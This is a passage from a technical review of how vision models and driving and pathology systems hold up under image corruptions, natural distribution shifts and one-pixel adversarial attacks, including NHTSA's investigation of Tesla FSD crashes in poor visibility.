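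Glass blur was most harmful at its mildest setting, where it lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points. It moves pixels around within small neighbourhoods and also smooths the picture, but in the published settings only the smoothing increases with severity. If the pixels move equally far at every setting, stronger smoothing may hide some of the disorder and make the image easier for a model to classify.

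In 30 percent of the MMBench comparisons and 56 percent of those on MMMU-Pro, a stronger corruption setting reduced accuracy no more than a milder one. Some of these cases must be due to chance. Saxena and colleagues used a fifth of each test (869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro), and most corruptions at the mildest setting changed accuracy by no more than a percentage point, so a few answers could change which setting appeared more harmful.

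The drop in accuracy also understates how many answers change. At the strongest settings on MMBench, corruptions changed 6.3 percent of answers from right to wrong and 1.8 percent from wrong to right. On MMMU-Pro the figures were 4.5 and 2.8 percent, so lucky corrections offset more than half of the new errors.

### Compressed models

Phones and robots often run compressed models, which store each weight with fewer bits. Erol compared a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with SmolVLM2-500M, a much smaller model with 16-bit weights. Both had answered correctly on all 100 test images. After moderate Gaussian blur, both were right on 97.

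Each model made three errors, too few to show whether either is more robust. The plausible drop for each ranges from zero to seven points. The experiment also used images that both models had already classified correctly, which probably favoured easy ones.

Erol also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 16-bit weights on the same images. It scored 97 percent both before and after the blur, which Erol takes as a sign that compression makes the model more sensitive. But the compressed version was equally accurate on the blurred images. It started at 100 percent only because Erol had chosen images it got right, so its score could not rise. A smaller Qwen model, with 3 billion weights, fell from 81 to 77 percent. This hints that size helps, but again the difference is only four images.

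### Tests from the second half of 2026

Stronger commercial models still lose accuracy on noisy pictures. *Modality Fault Lines* (August 2026) covers 14 models that accept text, images and sound, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Visual noise lowered accuracy by an average of 11.6 points for the six proprietary models and 11.3 for the eight open ones, so the proprietary models had no general advantage. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus lost only 3.3 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to improve under five visual corruptions, but the study cautions that its results for covered and brightened pictures may understate the damage.

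*BRUCE* (August 2026) tests GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.7, InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B on science questions with corrupted pictures. On one set of chemistry questions, Claude Opus 4.7 degraded the most, far more than the two older open models. On another set, it got every multiple-choice question wrong even with clean pictures. Guessing would have scored higher, so the scoring program may have misread Claude's answers, and Claude's other results in this study need independent confirmation.

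The newest model in these tests is GLM-5.3, a language model that researchers connected to an image network for *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (October 2026). Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, on a scale where colours run from 0 to 1, caused no measurable loss of accuracy on MMMU-Pro. In a separate test of stronger noise, accuracy fell from 61.1 percent to 55.6 percent at 0.25 and 51.7 percent at 0.5. The results might be better or worse with a different image network.

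## What corruption scores say about other distribution shifts

Most people who use a classifier run it on photographs from a new camera, video frames or pictures of unfamiliar places, not on the corrupted images in ImageNet-C. A good corruption score helps them only if the classifier also makes fewer errors on those pictures, and researchers disagree about how often that happens. Robustness to one-pixel attacks needs a separate measure, because the attacker chooses the change after seeing how the network responds.

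### A chosen pixel and a faulty pixel

Adding fog to every image in a collection is a covariate shift that is the same for every network tested. A one-pixel attack searches for a change that makes a particular network fail, so its success rate does not measure how often that network would fail on images from a camera.

A camera with a faulty pixel does produce a natural one-pixel shift, since the fault has nothing to do with the classifier. Let $q(x)$ be the fraction of an image's one-pixel variants that change a correct label. The share of images with a new error is then

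$$\mathbb{E}[q(x)] \ \text{ for a random fault}, \qquad \mathbb{P}\big(q(x) > 0\big) \ \text{ for a perfect attack}.$$

The error rate from random single-pixel faults depends on how many of an image's variants cause an error, while a perfect attack succeeds if there is even one. The random searches by Su and colleagues fit values of $q$, the fraction of variants that cause an error, from about one in 100 to one in 80,000, depending on how many trials they ran. If 30 percent of images had such a $q$ and the rest had no vulnerable pixels, a perfect attack would succeed on 30 percent of images, but a random fault would cause an error on at most 0.3 percent, and possibly on only 0.0004 percent.

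In *Strategies for Robust Image Classification*, Cavey, Dolan and Stock (2020) measured the effect of random pixel faults directly. They altered one to five randomly placed pixels in each test image and repeated this 25 times. Dead pixels were black, hot pixels were white, and stuck pixels had a random colour. Hot pixels did the most damage, but they lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network only from 87 to roughly 81 percent.

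Attack success rates and accuracy usually have different denominators. Vargas and Su, for example, count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, while accuracy covers all images. If a one-pixel attack succeeded on 30 percent of the images that Cavey and colleagues' network classified correctly, the network's accuracy would fall to 0.87 × 0.70, or 61 percent, a far larger drop than five random pixels cause.

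Random faults are sometimes more harmful. On MNIST digits, stuck pixels lowered accuracy by about 30 percent and hot pixels by about 45 percent, perhaps because a white dot on a black background resembles part of a digit. In the exhaustive search of a different MNIST network, only 2.16 percent of images had a vulnerable pixel, so the result must depend heavily on the network.

Real sensor faults are usually weaker than these simulations. According to the review *Temporal Image Forensics* (2025), hot pixels are the most common defect, and several studies of real cameras found no completely stuck pixels. A hot pixel adds brightness that grows with exposure time. In one study, only 2 to 3 percent of the defective pixels were at full brightness at a fairly high sensitivity setting. Averaging pixels during resizing would also nearly erase a single fault, because a 12-megapixel photograph has about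 240 pixels for every pixel of a 224 × 224 image.

### Accuracy on newly collected photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* is the largest comparison of synthetic and natural shifts. Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. They call a shift natural if the test uses unmodified images, such as new photographs or video frames, and synthetic if it uses images modified by corruptions or attacks.

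For networks with standard training, accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on new photographs almost perfectly. The new scores were lower, but they rose steadily with the old ones. A network can therefore do better than another on new photographs just because it is better at classifying photographs in general. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

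Here $\text{acc}_1$ is a network's ordinary accuracy, $\text{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on the shifted images, and $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that one would expect from its ordinary accuracy. They found $\beta$ by fitting a straight line to the standard networks after a logit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent:

$$\ln\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)} = a\,\ln\frac{x}{1-x} + b$$

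Suppose standard networks that score 76 percent on the ordinary test usually score 64 percent on new photographs, and those that score 80 percent usually score 68. A network that scores 76 and 66 percent has an effective robustness of +2 points. A network that scores 80 and 67 percent has an effective robustness of −1 point, although it makes fewer errors on both tests.

A model can improve greatly on corrupted images with little improvement on new photographs. This happened with a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix when it was tested on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original process.

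| ResNet-50 | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on corruptions (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.13 | 41.59 | −0.77 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.82 | 58.29 | −0.08 |

Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 16.7 points, and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose by 0.69 points. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, which lowered the expected accuracy on ImageNetV2, so the actual gain there was less than 0.69 points. Even that gain may be due to chance, since other ResNet-50s with standard training and similar ordinary accuracy had effective robustness as high as 0.31 points.

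Taori and colleagues then measured how closely robustness to corruptions tracked effective robustness on each natural shift, leaving out the standard networks.

| Test | Images | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected as for ImageNet | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet | Objects in a variety of scenes | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | Single video frames | 0.61 |
| YTBB-Robust | Single frames from YouTube videos | 0.52 |

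Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounts for about 6 percent of the variation on ImageNetV2 and 37 percent on the first set of video frames.

Some single corruptions were better predictors than the average, but training on them did not necessarily help. Robustness to ImageNet-C's brightness files had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Yet a ResNet-50 trained on brightened images had an effective robustness of −0.28, close to the −0.36 of a comparable network without that training. A network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point of accuracy when saturation changed, while an ordinary one lost 12. But the two lost 18 and 19 points when the researchers scored each video by the worst of its neighbouring frames.

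Adversarial training did improve effective robustness on that worst-frame test, by an average of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust. But adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than the ordinary network, because they were much less accurate to begin with.

Training on much more data was the only remedy that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not always work. The best network trained this way reduced the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but another, trained on 300 million images, had an effective robustness of −0.23.

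### Real blur, drawings and shopfronts

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with different test images. They introduced DeepAugment and collected two sets of images: 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, and ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50, including on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them.

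| Test images | Ordinary training (%) | DeepAugment and AugMix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, clean | 23.9 | 24.2 |
| ImageNet-C, four blurs | 65 | 45 |
| Real blurry photographs | 58.7 | 51.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 63.9 | 53.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 97.8 | 96.1 |

Error on clean images rose slightly, so better ordinary accuracy cannot explain the gains on real blur and renditions. The improvement was 20 points on artificial blur but 7 points on real blur, so the synthetic test overstated the benefit. It was still a good guide to which networks would do best. Among nine versions of ResNet-50, the one with both augmentations made the fewest errors on both kinds of blur, and the adversarially trained one made the most.

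The same kinds of training hardly helped when the test pictures came from a different country. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise 20 types of business from Google StreetView pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an error rate of 27.2 percent on pictures from those countries and 56.7 percent on pictures from France. AugMix lowered the French figure to 55.4 percent, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1 percent. Neither method creates new styles of architecture. Results were similar on clothing photographs with different viewpoints and zoom, where most gains came with gains on ordinary test images.

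Hendrycks and colleagues call their findings a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which is fair for blur and partly fair for renditions. But their results for shopfronts and clothing count against it as a general claim.

### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of test images. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their comparison and found that the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on it, but −0.08 on ImageNetV2. Both augmentations distort colours and textures, as do the paintings and embroidery in ImageNet-R, whereas ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs. ImageNetV2 may also leave less room for improvement. Engstrom and colleagues estimated that correcting a statistical bias in how its photographs were chosen would shrink the loss of accuracy from 11–14 points to 3.6.

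The correlation also depends on which networks are included. On ImageNet-R, the correlation with corruption robustness was 0.35 across all the non-standard networks but 0.76 across those with robustness training other than adversarial training. Adversarially trained networks probably weakened the overall correlation, because they often did well on renditions but poorly on corruptions such as fog.

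Two measures of robustness can also be correlated only because both are related to ordinary accuracy. Gu and colleagues reported correlations of nearly 0.95 between stability on video and accuracy under changes of colour. Taori and colleagues later adjusted for ordinary accuracy and found correlations between about 0.1 and 0.5, although their more carefully checked videos may account for part of the difference. Raw accuracy is the right measure for choosing a network to use, but effective robustness, which adjusts for ordinary accuracy, is better for testing whether a training method helps specifically with the shift.

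Networks with nearly equal corruption scores can still differ on natural shifts. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 65.3 with AugMix and 65.8 with pretraining on a larger ImageNet collection, but its error rates on ImageNet-R were 58.9 and 62.8 percent. The second rate was only about one point lower than with ordinary training. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images lowered a larger network's ImageNet-R error from 57.5 to 24.2 percent, but Instagram contains many drawings and other renditions, so ImageNet-R may no longer have been a shift for that network. Li and colleagues found a similar overlap between web images and ImageNet-C.

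### Changing the light and the camera

ImageNet-C's programs alter finished digital pictures, but Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, changed how a camera took the picture. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with the ceiling lamps on and off. They also varied the shutter speed, the aperture and the ISO, which sets the sensor's sensitivity to light. Their dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs from 200 classes.

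The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 after further training with different images. All three tests use the same classes.

| Further training | Clean (%) | ImageNet-C (%) | ImageNet-ES (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Also simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Also DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Cropping, resizing and flipping, with half the images from ImageNet-ES | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |

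Adding DeepAugment and AugMix improved accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on the camera photographs by 1.3. Training on other photographs from the same camera and screen helped much more.

Another of Baek and colleagues' results, by contrast, suggests that augmentation helps. They tested the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues had released after full training with both augmentations. It was 61.4 percent accurate across the manual camera settings, compared with 50.2 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. With automatic exposure, the accuracies were 53.3 and 32.2 percent. The first experiment is a weak test of augmentation because its further training used only about 1,000 original photographs. The second is also flawed, because Baek and colleagues list the released network as having trained on a larger ImageNet collection. The two results therefore do not settle whether these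 augmentations help with changes of light and camera settings.

Newer and larger models were more accurate, but they still did much worse at the manual settings. The largest DINOv2 model scored 94.7 percent on the original photographs and 79.6 percent across those settings. Choosing good settings helped as much as choosing a better model. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 80.1 percent at its best settings. But Baek and colleagues picked those settings using the test results, so a camera that had to choose in advance would probably do worse.

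A glowing screen also reflects light differently from a solid object. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) therefore introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, with 192,000 photographs of subjects that do not emit light. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains that these are printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, which is more realistic but still leaves out the shadows and depth of real objects. Results from different camera studies are also hard to combine because, as *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) points out, the studies often lack a common scale of severity like the one in ImageNet-C.

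### Using a corruption score as a forecast

Recent studies are smaller than Taori and colleagues' comparison, but they support its main warnings. *ConceptScope* (2025) tested 34 networks trained on ImageNet, including transformers, and found that those with higher accuracy on typical photographs tended to do better on unusual ones and on sketches. Clean accuracy is therefore a sensible first guide for ordinary photographs from a new source. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compared vision transformers trained in different ways and found that their ranking on natural shifts did not hold on ImageNet-C. That result is tentative because the ImageNet-C test included only one network for each of two of the three training methods.

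A corruption score is more useful when the test closely resembles the degradation that occurs in use. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of common edit, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes. They measured how much each edit changed a model's internal representation of an image, and this measurement helped predict the loss of accuracy in tasks that used the representation.

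But a synthetic corruption may not resemble the real condition of the same name. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared the two for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The correlation between average performance on synthetic corruptions and performance in real bad conditions was 0.76. For individual conditions it varied widely:

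| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The results for fog and night are good reasons to keep collecting real pictures of such conditions, although Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that this is no longer necessary. They also used raw scores, so much of the overall correlation may have arisen because some networks were better at the task in general.

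The average over severities can hide differences too. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applied seven levels of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption and found that the ranking of networks changed with the level. Networks for a camera exposed only to mild haze therefore need to be compared at mild settings. Researchers now often test on both corruptions and other distribution shifts. *WISE-ATTA* (2026), for example, uses ImageNet-C alongside sketches, renditions and ImageNet-A.

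Forecasting an error rate also requires knowing how often each condition occurs. Suppose 90 percent of a camera's pictures are clear and 10 percent are blurry, and the error rates are those that Hendrycks and colleagues measured for clean images and real blur. The ordinary ResNet-50 would then misclassify 0.9 × 23.9 + 0.1 × 58.7, or 27.4 percent of the pictures, and the version with DeepAugment and AugMix would misclassify 27.0 percent. The 23-point improvement in mCE would therefore correspond to about four fewer errors per thousand pictures. This is only a rough estimate, because the blurry photographs cover just 100 classes.

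## Degraded and altered images in driving and medicine

Driving systems and medical software do more than assign one label to an image, so a classifier's scores are only a rough guide to how well they work on degraded images. More direct evidence comes from simulations, controlled camera tests and accident reports. In a simulation, a program alters stored images, which allows an exact comparison with the originals, but the changes may not match real fog or a real camera fault. In a controlled camera test, researchers record the same scene under different conditions. Baek and colleagues, for example, photographed a screen at different camera settings. Accident reports describe real conditions and harm, but they often leave several possible causes.

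### Finding objects in corrupted street scenes

A driving system has to find each object and its position, a task called object detection. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C to three image datasets. It scored detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses an object, reports one that isn't there, or puts one in the wrong place. The table gives results for Faster R-CNN, a standard detector at the time.

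| Pictures | Clean score | Average corrupted score | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC, everyday photographs | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60 |
| COCO, everyday scenes | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50 |
| Cityscapes, street scenes | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33 |

The detector did worst on street scenes, which contain many small objects. Adding copies of the training images restyled as paintings raised its score on corrupted street scenes from 12.2 to 17.2 and hardly changed its score on clean ones.

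The same training helped in a more realistic simulation, in which fog hides distant objects more than near ones. At the thickest setting, an object 50 metres away keeps about 37 percent of its colour. In this fog, the ordinary detector's score fell from 36.4 to 18.7, while the one trained with repainted pictures scored 26.2. These detectors are several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to how detectors in current cars perform.

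### Real rain, snow and darkness

Michaelis and colleagues also used BDD100k, a collection of real driving videos. A detector trained on clear-weather pictures scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. Another, trained on daytime pictures, scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night. Adding repainted pictures to the training data raised the scores to 28.0 in rain, 24.2 in snow and 22.5 at night.

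The losses in real rain and snow were much smaller than in the simulations, partly because the weather was often mild. Many of the "rainy" pictures show only a wet road. The snowy and clear pictures also show different streets and traffic, so some of the difference in results may not be due to snow.

Michaelis and colleagues conclude that results on their simulated corruptions predict performance in real conditions, but their figures only partly support this. Training only on repainted pictures raised the corrupted Cityscapes score from 12.2 to 14.7, but the detector trained that way on BDD100k did worse than the ordinary one in real snow (18.7 against 23.6) and at night (16.8 against 21.5). Choosing a training method by its score on corrupted street scenes could therefore result in a worse detector for winter roads.

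### Using the previous moment to repair a bad view

Many newer driving systems combine several cameras into a single map of the surroundings, seen from above. This bird's-eye view gives the system another way to deal with a bad picture, because most of the scene was already there a moment earlier. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, developed an addition to such systems that predicts the current map from the previous one and the car's own movement. It then looks in the current pictures for information that fits the prediction:

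$$f_t^{\text{rec}} = f_t^{\text{pred}} + \alpha \cdot \text{CrossAttn}\big(f_t^{\text{pred}},\, f_t^{\text{corrupt}}\big)$$

Here $f_t^{\text{pred}}$ is the predicted map, $f_t^{\text{corrupt}}$ is the map from the current pictures, and CrossAttn is an attention step that selects matching information from it. The system learns $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of this information to add.

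Zhuo and colleagues trained the addition on five kinds of damage and tested it on those and five new ones. The table gives the percentage overlap between the predicted and correct vehicle areas, averaged over three severities. LSS and BEVFormer are existing bird's-eye-view systems. FGSM, PGD and C&W are attacks that slightly change many pixels.

| Damage | In training? | LSS | LSS with RESBev | BEVFormer | BEVFormer with RESBev |
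|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 | 47.0 |
| Fog | Yes | 9.9 | 28.4 | 25.3 | 38.9 |
| Excess brightness | Yes | 9.8 | 28.4 | 25.7 | 38.7 |
| Lost frames | Yes | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.9 | 38.8 |
| FGSM | Yes | 10.3 | 28.4 | 21.5 | 38.8 |
| PGD | Yes | 9.2 | 31.5 | 18.7 | 38.9 |
| Snow | No | 10.3 | 28.4 | 28.1 | 38.9 |
| Darkness | No | 8.1 | 28.4 | 28.1 | 39.8 |
| Noise | No | 8.6 | 28.3 | 21.6 | 39.3 |
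| Camera failure | No | 10.1 | 28.3 | 27.5 | 39.7 |
| C&W | No | 8.8 | 30.8 | 17.6 | 39.7 |

The gains were as large on new kinds of damage as on familiar ones. This would make sense if the system relies mainly on its prediction, which does not depend on the kind of damage in the current image. In a separate test, the prediction alone scored 26.7 with LSS and 35.5 with BEVFormer, over 90 percent of the full method's score.

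Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor, which relies on past data, cannot foresee a car that suddenly enters the scene, so they added the step that uses the current images. The method held up when 50 consecutive frames were corrupted, with the LSS score in fog falling only from 28.4 to 27.9. But an average over all vehicles could still hide poor performance on those that first appear in fog, which may be the most dangerous.

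The researchers simulated all of this damage on the driving dataset nuScenes. "Darkness", for example, multiplies the brightness of daytime or night-time pictures by a constant, without adding the noise and headlight glare of a real night. Speed is another obstacle, as BEVFormer processed 2.4 frames per second with the addition in the researchers' test, compared with 2.7 without it. At the slower rate, a car at 100 kilometres per hour covers almost 12 metres between frames.

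### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating Tesla's driver assistance system, FSD, after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. FSD steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary.

FSD relies only on cameras to detect what is on the road. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and introduced software meant to detect when the cameras have poor visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), this software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. By 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, including the fatal one. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar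 conditions, and in each of those FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation that covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. It also began examining six more crashes that may be related. Tesla had started updating the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. In its own analysis, Tesla found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

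NHTSA has not established that a perception error caused the crashes. It says that the data "raise concerns", and the defect it alleges is a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, which is a different fault from failing to recognise a car. A vehicle detector could miss a car in fog while the warning software works properly and the driver brakes in time. The missed vehicles are good evidence that perception failed in some crashes, but a late warning or an inattentive driver could also have contributed.

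In NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from July, the regulator asked Tesla for the evidence it would need to separate these causes. The questions cover:

- how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare
- how often the visibility software gives false alarms and how often it misses bad conditions
- why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its sound
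- an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of using cameras alone.

Controlled camera tests that measure detection distance in real fog and glare could help connect the simulations to the crashes. Nine crashes could be a high or low rate, depending on how far people drove with FSD in poor visibility. NHTSA asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage in fog or glare. It also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

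Tesla had until August 12 to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the 24 questions to September 23. The investigation was still open on August 6, 2026, the date of the memo.

### One-pixel changes to images of tumour tissue

Pathologists count dividing cells in a tumour to judge how fast it is growing, and software can help with the count. In *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020) attacked one such program, IBM's MAX breast cancer detector. The images were tiles of 64 × 64 pixels from TUPAC16, a collection of 500 digitised microscope slides. The detector scored each tile from 0 (normal) to 1 (containing a dividing cell).

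The attacks targeted only tiles that the detector had classified correctly and confidently, and used differential evolution with 200 candidate pixels. An attack succeeded if it moved the score past 0.5.

| Original label | Tiles attacked | Successes | Success rate, all tiles (%) | Published rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing cell | 5,343 | 3,407 | 64 | 91 |
| Normal | 80,725 | 173 | 0.2 | 84 |

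The published rates are higher because they leave out every search that stopped after its first set of candidates. Searches stopped this early when all the candidates had nearly the same effect, and Korpihalkola and colleagues themselves count them as failures. The rates for all tiles are therefore the better measure of vulnerability. Changing one pixel could often make the detector miss a dividing cell, but it could almost never make the detector mistake normal tissue for a dividing cell.

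Hiding one cell does not necessarily change a diagnosis, because the growth estimate depends on many cells. If the detector had found 20 dividing cells in separate tiles, altering one pixel in each tile would hide about 13 of them at the 64 percent success rate. That could matter to a patient, but it would require a separate search for each tile.

The attacker would not need the network's weights, but would have to submit altered tiles and read the scores. A successful search on a tile with a dividing cell took 44 generations on average, or about 9,000 submissions. The attacker would also have to change the image after the scanner produced it and before the detector received it. Someone with that access could change many more pixels, swap two patients' images or perhaps alter the result itself.

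The altered pixels were also easy to see because most were pure yellow, which stands out against the purple and pink of commonly stained tissue. Korpihalkola and colleagues expect such changes to be easy to defend against, and a median filter would remove many isolated yellow pixels.

Ordinary differences between laboratories may be a more common problem than attacks. Korpihalkola and colleagues suspect that the detector had learned to associate large dark blobs with dividing cells. If so, a stronger stain or a darker scanner setting might also cause errors, but the researchers did not test this. Michaelis and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays failed to cope with small changes in its data.

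### Whether one pixel could survive outside the computer

The pathology attack worked on files that went straight to the detector. A change made in the physical world, or earlier in the processing, would first have to survive several steps that weaken it.

Resizing an image by averaging neighboring pixels weakens an altered pixel just as it weakens a faulty one. Some programs skip pixels instead, which either keeps the altered pixel at full strength or removes it.

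**Compression.** JPEG rounds 64 numbers for each block of pixels, one for each of 64 wave patterns. If one pixel differs from a plain background by $A$ levels, it changes each number by at most $A/4$, so a difference of 200 levels changes each by at most 50. Rounding to multiples of more than 100 removes almost all of this change, but rounding to the nearest multiple of 10 preserves much of it, so light compression is a weak defence. Many JPEG files also store colour at half the resolution in each direction, which spreads one pixel's yellow tint over four pixels.

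A faulty pixel in a car's camera stays at the same place on the sensor while a road sign moves across the picture. Even if changing a pixel at one position on the sign can cause an error, the fault will line up with that position only briefly. In a slide scanner, the same fault would tend to mark many tiles.

If a classifier receives a 60-centimetre road sign as a 32 × 32 picture, each pixel covers a square about 1.9 centimetres wide, so a sticker of that size could in principle imitate a one-pixel change. But a sticker half a pixel out of line in both directions covers a quarter of each of four pixels, and each receives only a quarter of the colour change. The alignment also shifts as the car approaches, and sunlight and shadow alter the colour. An attacker would do better with a larger sticker designed to work from many positions, though this would no longer be a one-pixel attack.

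### Claims that go beyond the experiments

Morshed and colleagues write that changing one pixel can "reliably induce high-confidence misclassification" in areas such as medical diagnosis and autonomous driving. The pathology results do not support "reliably", because only 17 percent of the tiles with dividing cells fell below a score of 0.05 and no normal tile rose above 0.95.

They also cite an experiment in which one-pixel attacks changed how a classifier recognized traffic signs, and describe this as a risk to vehicles. Mislabeling a digital picture of a sign shows a weakness in the classifier. The change would be dangerous on the road only if it also worked when captured by the car's camera, persisted over enough frames and affected how the car drives.

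Korpihalkola and colleagues suggest that accidental one-pixel errors in copying or transmitting an image could also have undesirable results, but their data make this unlikely for normal tissue. In 99.7 percent of normal tiles, the search stopped after trying 200 pixels spread over the tile, and the average change in score was 0.001. Accidental errors are a more plausible concern for tiles with dividing cells, where changing one of the first 200 pixels sometimes had a large effect.

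Simulated corruptions are more relevant to ordinary driving than one-pixel attacks, but detection scores do not directly measure how often a car would crash. Average precision can fall because a detector misses distant parked cars that do not affect the journey, and it can stay high when the detector misses a single pedestrian in the car's path.

Some safety claims also go beyond the evidence. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about its difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether that statement matches how the system performs in testing and on the road.
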